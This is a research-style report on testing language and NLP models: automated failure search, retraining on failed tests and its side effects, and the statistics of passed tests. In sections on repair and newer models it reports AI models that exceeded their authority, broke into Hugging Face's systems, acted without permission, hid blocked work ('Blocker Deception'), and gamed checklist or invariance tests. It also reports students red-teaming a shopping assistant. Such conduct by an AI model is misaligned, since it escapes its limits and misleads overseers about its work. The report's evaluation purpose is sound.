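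The researchers ran this search for two or three hours at a time on six language models, using unsafe requests, and on two navigation assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other automated methods. The share of its unsafe requests that caused a failure ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

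Two experts reviewed 50 generated navigation requests and found 93.5% of them valid on average. The researchers also compared the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies, with human labels. Its F1 score was 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation, so a fair number of the counted failures are probably mistakes by the judge. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), only 19 of 312 automatically identified failures remained after human review.

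A search that rewards failure also tends to return to the same weak spot. In a follow-up with over a million tests, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, acknowledged that STELLAR exposed only a narrow set of failure modes. They built two versions that also reward distance from failures already found. To compare variety, they pooled every method's failures, grouped similar ones into clusters, and counted how many clusters an equally large sample from each method reached. Here are the results for two of the 18 set-ups, averaged over repeated runs:

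| Method | GPT-4o, unsafe requests: failures | Clusters reached | BMW navigation with GPT-5: failures | Clusters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 216 | 58% | 191 | 94% |
| STELLAR-D (random replacements) | 96 | 74% | 137 | 99% |
| STELLAR-DS (most distant replacements) | 114 | 69% | 142 | 100% |
| Random sampling | 77 | 76% | 123 | 95% |

On unsafe requests, choosing combinations at random found the fewest failures, but they were the most varied. Across all six models in that case study, samples of failures from random choice reached 65% of the clusters on average, and samples from STELLAR reached 50%. The samples were equal in size, so STELLAR's full collection may cover more than these figures suggest. A team that ranked the four methods by failure count would have chosen the one with the least varied failures. The percentages include only clusters that at least one of the methods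 found, so a method could reach 100% and still miss other kinds of failure.

### What people still supply

Each of these systems starts with some prior knowledge. AdaTest needs a topic. STELLAR needs features, and its subjects for unsafe requests came from 13 categories in an existing safety benchmark. Its search can find unexpected combinations of subject, slang and misspelling, but it can't find a category outside those 13. SURF, a tool that *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes for finding unintended behaviour in the newest models, starts with a written description of the failure to look for.

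Someone must also choose the score used to rank proposals, which affects which ones people read. In the AdaTest++ study, a tester found that "He was born into a wealthy family" was classified as positive and "He was born into a poor family" as negative. If the tester had been ranking proposals by the probability of "negative", as in the identity example, the sentence about wealth would have been at the bottom of the list, and no one might have read it even if AdaTest had generated it.

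People also decide what counts as a failure. For the navigation assistants, STELLAR's judge scored each reply on whether it addressed the request (with a weight of 0.55), was concise (0.3) and offered a next step (0.15). A total below 0.75 counted as a failure, so a reply with full marks for addressing the request and offering a next step would still fail, with 0.70, if it scored zero for conciseness. BMW's experts helped to choose these criteria, and another company might accept longer replies.

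Testers can delegate this judgement to an AI helper without meaning to. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to attack a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One AI helper suggested attacks, another flagged failures and a third drafted reports. The helper that flagged failures did so in 275 of the 310 exchanges, although only 51 counted as successful attacks. The students still recorded the same type of failure as the helper in 96% of the flagged exchanges, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

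### Which kinds of new test have appeared?

There is strong evidence that language models can find new examples of known faults. Every system described here produces them faster than people do, and sentences like the one about the eggs would be hard to find by hand.

There is also good, if mostly anecdotal, evidence that language models can suggest new subtopics. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave AdaTest to a team whose classifier picked out tasks from emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to generate data for fixing them. In an hour, two members found types of sentence they hadn't thought of testing, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They had tested whether changing a person's name affected the result but had never replaced the name with "I", a change that caused failures. In another trial, a bilingual speaker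 with no technical background looked for gender errors in a translation system. The speaker found four errors working alone, using sentences about family members and professions, and 32 with AdaTest, in sentences about a much wider range of people.

BMW provides the clearest comparison with what testers already knew. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert who had tested such systems for seven years. Earlier testing had found six of the types, and a seventh in a different form. The other two were new malfunctions, though not unfamiliar kinds of harm. In one, a distorted request led the assistant to search for the wrong name ("I could not find ae supermarket"). In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions about a search filter. The comparison relies on one expert's recollection, but it shows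 that an automated search can add items to an experienced team's list.

More direct attempts to find new categories have had less success. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) began with six known families of rewording that can make a language model change a correct answer. It then had a generator reword 241 exam questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly, without directing it to those families. The search was good at picking out rewordings that would cause failures, but it found no new family that could be reused on other questions. The experiment covered one model and one search method, so a different search might do better.

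The shopping experiment had a similar result. With AI help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each student tried an average of 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not otherwise have imagined, although six said the suggestions narrowed their own ideas. The average number of failure types each student covered barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6. As a group, the students had reached all eight types without help, but Park and colleagues had fixed those types in advance, so there was no separate label for any new type.

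Other tools try to derive the categories of failure from the failures themselves. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, groups individual errors into recurring patterns and ties each one to a test case whose answer can be verified. This avoids a fixed list of failure types, but it works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong. It could miss an unnamed harm, which may consist of answers that nobody yet considers wrong.

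No study here shows a model discovering such a harm, and most could not have shown it, because people had chosen the categories or the score beforehand. A tester may still recognise a new harm in an example without having been able to think of it, and AdaTest++ makes that more likely by showing people outputs they didn't ask for. But in the security experiment, many reviewers were shown the outdated password method and missed the problem because they didn't know the method was unsafe.

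## Does repairing failed tests make a system behave better?

A failed test leads to a change only if the system's developers act on the result, which they can do in four main ways.

The bluntest response to a failed test is to block the release. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model's planned October launch. In internal tests, the model had acted without users' permission and not accurately disclosed what it did. Cancelling the launch kept these faults away from customers but didn't repair them.

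Developers can also change the training data and retrain the model, for example by giving a sentiment classifier more neutral sentences that mention religions. They can fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on the failed tests or on cases like them. If the system is a language model that follows instructions, they can leave the model as it is and add a sentence to its prompt.

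Most of the controlled experiments concern further training. Further training usually raises the score on the tests used, but it is much less certain to improve how the system handles anything else.

### The trouble with training on tests

The airline's classifier from earlier labelled as negative 216 of 240 sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." If the developer trained it on 120 of the 240 sentences and tested it on the other 120, the pass rate would probably rise to nearly 100%. But "negative" is the wrong label for all 240, so the classifier might only have learned that anything ending in "but it wasn't" isn't negative. It would then pass the test and still mislabel "I thought the plane would be comfortable, but it wasn't."

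Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a dilemma: developers who ignore the failures lose the chance to fix them, but training on the failures may produce a model that overfits the tests. Developers could not detect this overfitting from the test score, which would then have the same weakness as held-out accuracy.

Their response was to measure how far the training carries over to tests that the model has not trained on. They remove part of the suite, train on the rest and score the model on the part they removed. They do this at three levels:

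- They remove one functionality, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", but keep the other tests of negation.
- They remove a whole capability, such as every test of negation.
- They remove a whole type of test, such as every directional test.

They repeat the procedure, leaving out each functionality in turn, and average the pass rates. The removed tests stand in for behaviours that nobody thought to test. The average probably overstates how well the system handles such behaviours, because the same people wrote the removed and remaining tests, often in a similar style. A behaviour that is really missing from the list may have less in common with the tests on it.

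### What carried over from HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) had already tried this on hate speech in *Checking HATECHECK*. They trained BERT on one of two collections of labelled tweets, then trained it further on part of HateCheck, the suite based on interviews and earlier research. They repeated the further training, each time leaving out one of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, one of its 11 capabilities or one of the seven groups that its cases target.

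The extra training made the model more accurate on functionalities and groups that had been left out of that training. The gain was larger for groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for all of them. A model trained on a template with six groups' names needs to learn very little more to handle a seventh. But the model also improved on at least one real tweet about a group that HateCheck doesn't cover. The probability it gave that the tweet, an insult to men, was hateful rose from 21% to 98%.

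The extra training didn't help when it left out a whole capability. Accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. A model could apparently learn one kind of negation from tests of another kind, but not from tests of slurs and threats. Its score on ordinary tweets also fell, for both collections.

To see why, the researchers looked for the tweets whose predictions had changed most. One was a request for a scholarship with a space between every letter. The model gave the correct label, non-hateful, a probability of 98% before the extra training and 1.4% afterwards. HateCheck has 173 cases with spaces between the letters, a trick people use to get past filters, and all are hateful. The model seems to have learned that the spacing itself is a sign of hate. Every threat in HateCheck is also hateful, and after training, the model flagged a tweet that boasted of shooting people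 but didn't target any protected group.

Röttger and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts for many of their hateful cases, but not for those with unusual spellings. This gap matters less if developers use the suite only for testing, because the spaced-out cases still show whether a classifier catches disguised hate, though not whether it raises false alarms. Training the classifier on these cases, however, causes false alarms.

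### Three tasks and a combined score

For their 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth used the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They wanted a score that would drop if a model passed the tests but became worse at its ordinary task. They chose the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite, $s_{\mathcal{T}}$, and the score on ordinary held-out data, $s_{\text{iid}}$:

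$$G = \frac{2 \, s_{\mathcal{T}} \, s_{\text{iid}}}{s_{\mathcal{T}} + s_{\text{iid}}}$$

The harmonic mean, $G$, is low if either number is low. A model that passes 90% of the tests but gets only 4% of ordinary questions right has an arithmetic mean of 47 but a $G$ of 7.7.

The table gives their results for two tasks, in per cent. They trained each model on ordinary data, then either stopped, continued with tests only, or continued with a mixture of tests and ordinary data. For reading comprehension, "ordinary accuracy" is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

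| Task and training | Ordinary accuracy | $G$, trained functionalities | $G$, unseen functionalities | $G$, unseen capabilities | $G$, unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: ordinary data only | 91.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment: then tests only | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment: then a mixture | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Reading: ordinary data only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
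| Reading: then tests only | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Reading: then a mixture | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

On sentiment, training on tests alone raises $G$ from 72.9 to 90.3. Working backwards through the formula, we find that the average pass rate on trained functionalities rose from about 60% to almost 100%. On capabilities that the model had not trained on, it reached about 80%. Measuring only the trained functionalities would therefore make the repair look twice as effective as it was on new capabilities.

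The repair raised $G$ but lowered accuracy on film reviews from 91.7% to 82.3%, which more than doubled the share of reviews that the model got wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often real users write sentences like those in the tests.

Even the gain on unseen capabilities may not show that training on tests of one linguistic skill improves another. The model had learned from film reviews labelled positive or negative, whereas many of the tests concern airlines and expect a neutral answer. Training on any part of the suite could teach the model to give neutral answers about flights, which would be useful to an airline and would also help the model pass the rest of the suite.

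Mixing in ordinary data recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. This order of training, with ordinary data first and then the mixture, was the most consistent of those Luz de Araujo and Roth tried. They combined each order with eight training methods, some designed to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, for a total of 24 combinations. On unseen capabilities, 20 of the 24 did significantly better than the original model at sentiment analysis, and seven did at detecting duplicate questions.

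On reading comprehension, none did, and the largest gain was about half a point. With the plain mixture, the pass rate on trained functionalities rose from about 56% to 97%, but on unseen capabilities it was only about 51%. A developer who trained on the suite and then reran it would have seen an almost perfect score, even though the model was probably no better on anything the suite left out.

### How a model passes with a useless answer

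The drop in reading comprehension, from 84.6% to 3.8%, is much too large to be ordinary forgetting. Luz de Araujo and Roth found models whose answer was always the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing.

Such answers are useless, but they satisfy an invariance test. To train on these tests, the researchers penalised the model whenever its prediction for an altered input, $\hat{y}_i$, differed from its prediction for the original, $\hat{y}_0$:

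$$\ell(\hat{y}_0, \hat{y}_i) = -\sum_{k} \hat{y}_0[k] \, \log \hat{y}_i[k]$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible answers. The formula does not use the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to everything with complete confidence gets a penalty of zero.

The suite also had minimum functionality tests, which, unlike the invariance tests, have correct answers. The models passed nearly all of them. They could pass both kinds of test because the two look different. The minimum functionality tests use short template passages such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." The invariance tests use altered Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, the same dataset as the ordinary questions. The models therefore answered the template questions correctly and gave their useless answer to anything that looked like Wikipedia, including every ordinary question.

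Researchers trained a sentiment model on invariance and directional tests alone. It labelled 95% of film reviews negative, when 47% were, and less than 0.3% of the minimum functionality cases negative, when 43% were.

Ordinary data prevents this because it gives the model Wikipedia passages with correct answers, but it is not the only remedy. One method adjusts only the final layer of the network. With tests only, it kept exact-match accuracy at 84.1%, but $G$ on trained functionalities reached only 76.1. Another method, Fish, treats each functionality as a separate environment and looks for changes that help in all of them. It kept accuracy at 84.0% with a $G$ of 90.6 on trained functionalities, but its $G$ on unseen capabilities was 66.0, slightly below the untreated model's.

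Training on one test can also make a model worse at a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not, even though the templates are nearly identical. A model trained on only the first kind may learn that swapping two names never changes the meaning, and then get every case of the second kind wrong, which is worse than it would have done with no training on either.

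Luz de Araujo and Roth did not recommend training on behavioural tests "in the current technological state", but their experiments used a fixed suite. A developer can also write new tests after each repair to find out what the repair has broken.

### Repairing in rounds

Ribeiro and Lundberg built a cycle of repair and retesting into AdaTest, the tool in which a language model proposes tests and a person selects them. After collecting failures, the tester trains the system on them, mixed in equal parts with the original training data. The tester then uses AdaTest to look for failures in the repaired system, and repeats the process until they become hard to find. Each batch loses its value as a test once the system has trained on it, but this doesn't matter much because new tests are easy to produce.

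The sentiment example with immigrants shows why one round is not enough. The classifier had wrongly labelled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" negative. The first repair fixed this, but the classifier then often labelled other sentences about immigration neutral too, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban", which the tester considered negative. The model had learned the simplest rule that fitted the new examples. The next round of testing exposed the rule, the tester added the new failures, and after a second repair the model labelled both kinds of sentence correctly.

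The researchers compared the loop with training on CheckList's templates. They used one RoBERTa model for duplicate questions and another for sentiment, and chose six topics per task on which the model did badly. For each topic, they trained one version of the model on 50 template cases and another on tests from the loop. The loop took about three rounds for duplicate questions and produced an average of 42 tests per topic. For sentiment, it took about four rounds and produced an average of 56. They then ran the full CheckList suites, counting a topic as fixed if its failure rate fell from above 20% to below it, and as broken if the rate rose from below 20% to above it.

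AdaTest's loop almost always fixed the topics it had trained on, and some others, without breaking any. Training on template data often broke topics. The repetitiveness of templates is not the only reason, since models trained on just the first round of AdaTest's more varied tests also tended to break topics. In the task of detecting duplicate questions, 22 of the 53 topics failed at the start. The loop fixed 11 of the 22 using about 250 tests from six topics. A rival method, which automatically rewrites existing sentences, used thousands of labelled examples to fix two topics and broke one.

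CheckList's suites might share some weaknesses with the data used for the repair, so results on other datasets are more convincing. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on all six topics. PAWS is a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, and DynaSent is a similarly difficult set for sentiment.

| Dataset | Before repair | Template data | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duplicate questions | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
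| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Ordinary sentiment data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Template data made the model much worse on PAWS, although its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. A developer who checked only the ordinary score would have missed the drop. The loop improved results on both difficult sets, which is good evidence that the models learned something beyond the tests. Still, 53.8% is a poor score on a task with two possible answers. The results are also of little use for judging how much work each method takes, because the template data came ready-made, while each repair loop needed several rounds of a person's attention.

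The loop caught a shortcut that would have been hard to anticipate. To teach the model that "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" are duplicates, the researchers trained it on pairs of the form "more X" and "less [opposite of X]". The repaired model then also treated "more British" and "less American" as duplicates, a mistake that no test in the CheckList suite covered.

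The team whose classifier picked out tasks from emails used the loop on it for about three hours. Repairs caused new faults there too. After the model learned that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it began labelling "the event will be attended by the dean" as one, until the next round corrected the error. The team then tested three versions of the classifier on two datasets from sources it had not used for training. The original had F1 scores of 51.4 and 54.4, a version trained on examples the team had earlier produced with GPT-3 scored 65.6 and 66.0, and the version from the loop scored 77.3 and 76.5.

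This is the most practical evidence that repairing failed tests can make a system better at its actual job. It comes from one team and one classifier that had plenty of room to improve, but the gain was large, and the team measured it on text unrelated to the tests.

### Faults that remained after the repair

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when failures became difficult to find, which could mean that few remained or that their search could no longer find the rest. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) retested the duplicate-question model on the six topics that the loop had "fixed". Their tool, CoDev, quickly found about five further kinds of bug in each topic, with many failures of each kind.

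CoDev trains a second, smaller model on examples of a single topic. This local model learns quickly because it has nothing else to learn. GPT-3 then writes new examples, and the software prioritises those where the local and main models disagree. At least one model must be wrong in each case, so each answer from the user corrects at least one of them. The process ends when the software can no longer find disagreements.

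In a small trial, a user wanted a sentiment classifier to treat statements about Islam fairly. The classifier already labelled all the user's starting examples correctly. CoDev then found that the main model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral. The user thought both labels were wrong. The starting examples had not shown which statements about Islam the user would consider negative.

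AdaTest deals with one topic at a time, so repairing a second topic can undo the repair of the first. Khani and Ribeiro tested this by training one model on data for an old topic and another on data for both the old topic and a new one. They then hand-labelled 50 sentences from the old topic on which the two models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, adding the new topic broke 24 of the 50 and fixed two. With CoDev's data, it broke seven and fixed five. For a second pair of topics, it broke 18 and fixed 18 with AdaTest's data, and broke nine and fixed 20 with CoDev's.

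These are shares of only the sentences on which a model's answer changed, so they don't mean that half of all sentences went wrong. CoDev also started with AdaTest's data and added to it, so part of the improvement may come from having more examples. But whichever tool is better, two repairs that each looked complete could still interfere with each other, so developers need to rerun the old tests, and preferably write new ones, after every repair.

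Khani and Ribeiro also showed that a biased set of examples can be badly misleading. They started with ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. Adding more reviews with the same bias raised the model's accuracy on biased reviews from 86.7% to 98.6%, but its accuracy on the full range of reviews containing those phrases fell from 82.6% to 80.7%. Testing only on biased reviews would therefore have given an excellent result for a model that had, if anything, become slightly worse. CoDev, starting from the same ten reviews, reached about 95% on both sets, although a highly accurate classifier supplied the labels in place of a person.

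All four people in the trial eventually reached a point where they couldn't label the sentences on which the local and main models still disagreed. That is at least a reason to stop, which the testers who wrote templates for Microsoft's offensive-content detector never found. The topic may still have faults, because the two models can make the same mistake and so not disagree. For this reason, CoDev sometimes samples sentences on which they agree. It also explores only the topics that its users bring to it.

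### Does this still apply to large language models?

BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models, and a few hundred examples can change them drastically. Current language models are trained on far more varied material, so the same experiments might turn out differently today. This report has no equally careful hold-out results for the newest models, but related work from 2025 and 2026 shows both repairs that generalise and the familiar side effects.

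In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues trained a language model with a different kind of checklist. Each instruction has its own checklist of yes/no questions about the response, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?"

Researchers used a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The model was given several responses of varying quality, then listed the ways a response could fail and weighted each item by importance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. The large model graded them on every item, with help from small programs for items that code could check exactly. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the small model to prefer the response with the higher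 weighted score.

The small model improved on all five benchmarks, which no other training method in the comparison achieved. On InFoBench, which checks how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets, its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. On IFEval, which mostly checks format, the average rose only from 77.3 to 78.6. Training with a leading reward model, which gives each response a single overall score, did better on one general conversation benchmark but made the model worse at following precise instructions.

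These results are more encouraging than those with BERT. A model can't succeed on 130,000 different lists by memorising a few templates, and the benchmarks used instructions from outside the training set. But the training and three of the five benchmarks reward meeting explicit requirements, so the results look more like a gain on unseen functionalities than on unseen capabilities. They don't show, for instance, whether the model became more honest or less biased.

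In early experiments, the small model also sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the individual items on the list. The researchers had to notice this problem themselves before they could correct it. They then added an item with the maximum weight to every list, requiring the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and to suit the context.

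OpenAI turned a known fault into a test after two of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped those limits in 48% of cases, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the two models may differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish which change was responsible. Nor did the improvement settle the broader problem. Cross reports that OpenAI withheld the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had exceeded its authority in other internal tests.

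OpenAI's replacements for GPT-6 Astra did better on some tests and worse on others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception".

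OpenAI released these models anyway and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which it says substantially reduce the omissions. An instruction is quick to write and, unlike the further training that damaged BERT, leaves the model's other abilities intact. But it works only in products that include it. A company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get Codex's instructions, so it would have to know about the fault, write its own instruction and test whether it works there.

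## What does a passed test show?

The sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon passed CheckList's fairness tests. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this didn't mean the services were fair, only that they weren't unfair enough to fail the tests. Later testing of the same three services confirmed the warning.

### Behaviours that had already passed

When Ribeiro and Lundberg started AdaTest from those fairness sentences, the first round of proposals exposed a failure: Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. Later rounds found more failures, such as "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

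Ribeiro and Lundberg then ran the enlarged collection on Google's service, which immediately failed tests on most topics but passed all those about immigration. One more round of proposals produced "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's service labelled negative. They added sentences like this one and ran the immigration tests on Amazon's service, which passed them all. Again, one more round found failures, including "I am a DREAMer". DREAMers are undocumented immigrants who came to the United States as children.

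Participants in the AdaTest user study also found many failures in two topics where Microsoft's service had done well on CheckList. Its failure rate had been 4% on a test that included clearly positive statements and 0% on negated positive ones. Some of the new failures were very close to sentences that the service got right. It labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. It labelled "I will not be coming back" negative, but switched to positive when the customer added "I am sure I can find a better place".

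Microsoft may have updated its service between the two studies, although Ribeiro and Lundberg treat it as the same model. The failures may also be rare, since a determined tester could find many even if the service handled 99% of negated sentences correctly. But passing the tests on a topic did not guarantee that the service would handle the next few sentences correctly.

### How much can 600 passes prove?

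Suppose a tester fills the template "I {negation} {verb} the {noun}" with three negations ("don't", "didn't" and "can't say I"), ten positive verbs and twenty nouns, and the classifier correctly labels all 600 resulting sentences negative. The tester wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If the sentences were independent draws from a large population, and the classifier failed a share $p$ of that population, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ draws would be $(1-p)^N$. The tester can look for the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

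$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a system passes all $N = 600$ test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

But the sentences are closely related. Suppose the outcome depends only on the negation, so that a classifier that handles "didn't" correctly in one sentence does so in all of them. The other 199 sentences with "didn't" then add no information. The tester has three observations instead of 600, and the formula gives a bound of 63%. A classifier that mishandled half of all negations would have a one in eight chance of passing.

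The truth probably lies between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the statistical adjustment for related questions as a "sliding scale" between treating every question as independent and counting each group of questions as one observation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey statistics, the design effect, which can place the template on that scale:

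$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)}$$

Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent cases, and $\bar{n}$ is the number of cases per group, which is 200 for each negation. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if sharing a negation has no effect on the outcome and 1 if it determines the outcome. The bounds in the middle rows are approximate.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent cases | Highest failure rate consistent with 600 passes |
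|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 201 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound about twenty times as high. The tester cannot estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there are no failures to check for clustering. Failures by another system on the same sentences are a better guide. If an older version failed every sentence with "can't say I" and passed all the others, the tester should assume a correlation near 1.

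Related questions increase the standard error much more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller found that allowing for them multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but by only 1.10 on a similar test called RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. In a more extreme case, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

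The usual error bars can't show how uncertain a perfect pass rate is, because the standard error of a pass rate $s$ is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, which is zero whenever $s = 1$, whether the tester ran three cases or 600. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars like these, which rely on the central limit theorem, with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that they also fail for grouped questions.

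These bounds apply only to the population from which the cases came. The tester ran every combination of the listed words, so the failure rate on those 600 sentences is exactly zero. The bounds concern other sentences that the same template could produce with different words, and they assume that the listed words are typical. One failure that AdaTest's participants found was "I couldn't wait to leave", which Microsoft's service labelled positive. This template couldn't produce that sentence with any choice of words. Another ten thousand cases from the template might lower the bound, but they wouldn't be evidence about how the classifier handles "couldn't wait".

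### Wrong expectations

These calculations also assume that every pass was correct. Someone usually investigates a failed test, and may find that the test was wrong and the classifier right. People rarely investigate a pass, so a wrong expectation can go unnoticed for as long as systems meet it.

CheckList's public test suite for duplicate questions contained such a mistake. One functionality covers relations that may hold in only one direction, as in "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" The CheckList paper correctly labels such pairs as non-duplicates, but Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released suite labelled them as duplicates. They assumed that this was unintended and corrected it. As released, the suite would have passed a model that wrongly treated these questions as duplicates.

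The mistake may have affected the published results. Ribeiro and colleagues report that RoBERTa failed 100% of the one-way pairs and also 100% of the pairs where order doesn't matter, such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and its reverse. If the labels were right, RoBERTa mistook each kind of relation for the other every time. But if the one-way pairs had the wrong label, a model that always answered "not duplicate" would produce the same two figures, and all its answers on the one-way pairs would be correct. This is an inference from the numbers, and neither paper reports it.

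Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the opposite mistake, in which a test marks a good answer as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts. When every model passes a test, the results don't show whether the test is broken, because every model would also pass a good test of an easy behaviour. To check the test, someone has to read the cases and decide independently what the answers should be.

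A test can also have a reasonable expectation but measure the wrong thing. Some of CheckList's directional tests add "really" or "a little" to a sentence and check how the classifier's confidence changes. Luz de Araujo and Roth object that confidence differs from strength of feeling. A classifier can be equally confident that a mild complaint and a furious one are negative. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a classifier handles "a little" correctly.

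### Changes too small to count

Testers also decide how much change to ignore. CheckList's invariance tests ignore a changed label if the probability moved by no more than 0.1, and its tests that add praise or insults to a tweet allow the same amount of movement in the wrong direction. This tolerance is reasonable because a nearly undecided classifier may switch labels after a trivial edit, and without it a suite would report many such switches as failures.

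Small changes can do harm when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a comment filter accepts anything with a probability of at least 0.5 of being harmless, and replacing an English name with an Arabic one lowers that probability by 0.05 in every comment. If the test counts only changes larger than 0.1 as failures, the failure rate is 0%. But if 8% of the comments originally scored between 0.50 and 0.55, the filter would reject nearly all of them because of the name. The tester could catch this by also reporting the average change, which is −0.05 here but would be about zero if the shifts were random.

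A test can also pass despite a large change in the predicted probability, as long as the label stays the same. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the filter still accepts the comment and the test passes. That drop may be harmless on one platform but matter on another, where every comment below 0.8 goes to a human moderator. How large a change the test should tolerate depends on what the operator does with the score.

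### Asking the same question again

Language models often generate words partly at random, so many of the failures that Cho and colleagues found disappeared when they repeated the test, and a pass can disappear just as easily.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five replies to each prompt, then a separate set of 150 replies to each. They counted an unsafe reply as a failure.

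| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed within 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs were enough to estimate the average, which barely changed, but not to show which prompts were safe. Some of the later failures are probably mistakes by the automated grader, which agreed with a human on 80% of a checked sample, but chance would produce this pattern. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs and a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150.

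The formula for the template also applies to repeated runs of a single prompt, with $N$ as the number of runs. One clean run is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%, five clean runs with up to 45%, and 150 with up to 2%. These results are evidence about that prompt only, so a tester who runs three prompts 200 times each has 600 results but no evidence about a fourth prompt.

Testers can't run every prompt 150 times, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict where the hidden failures were. They trained a separate model on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. The ranking is useful for deciding what to rerun, though most hidden failures were among the lower-ranked prompts.

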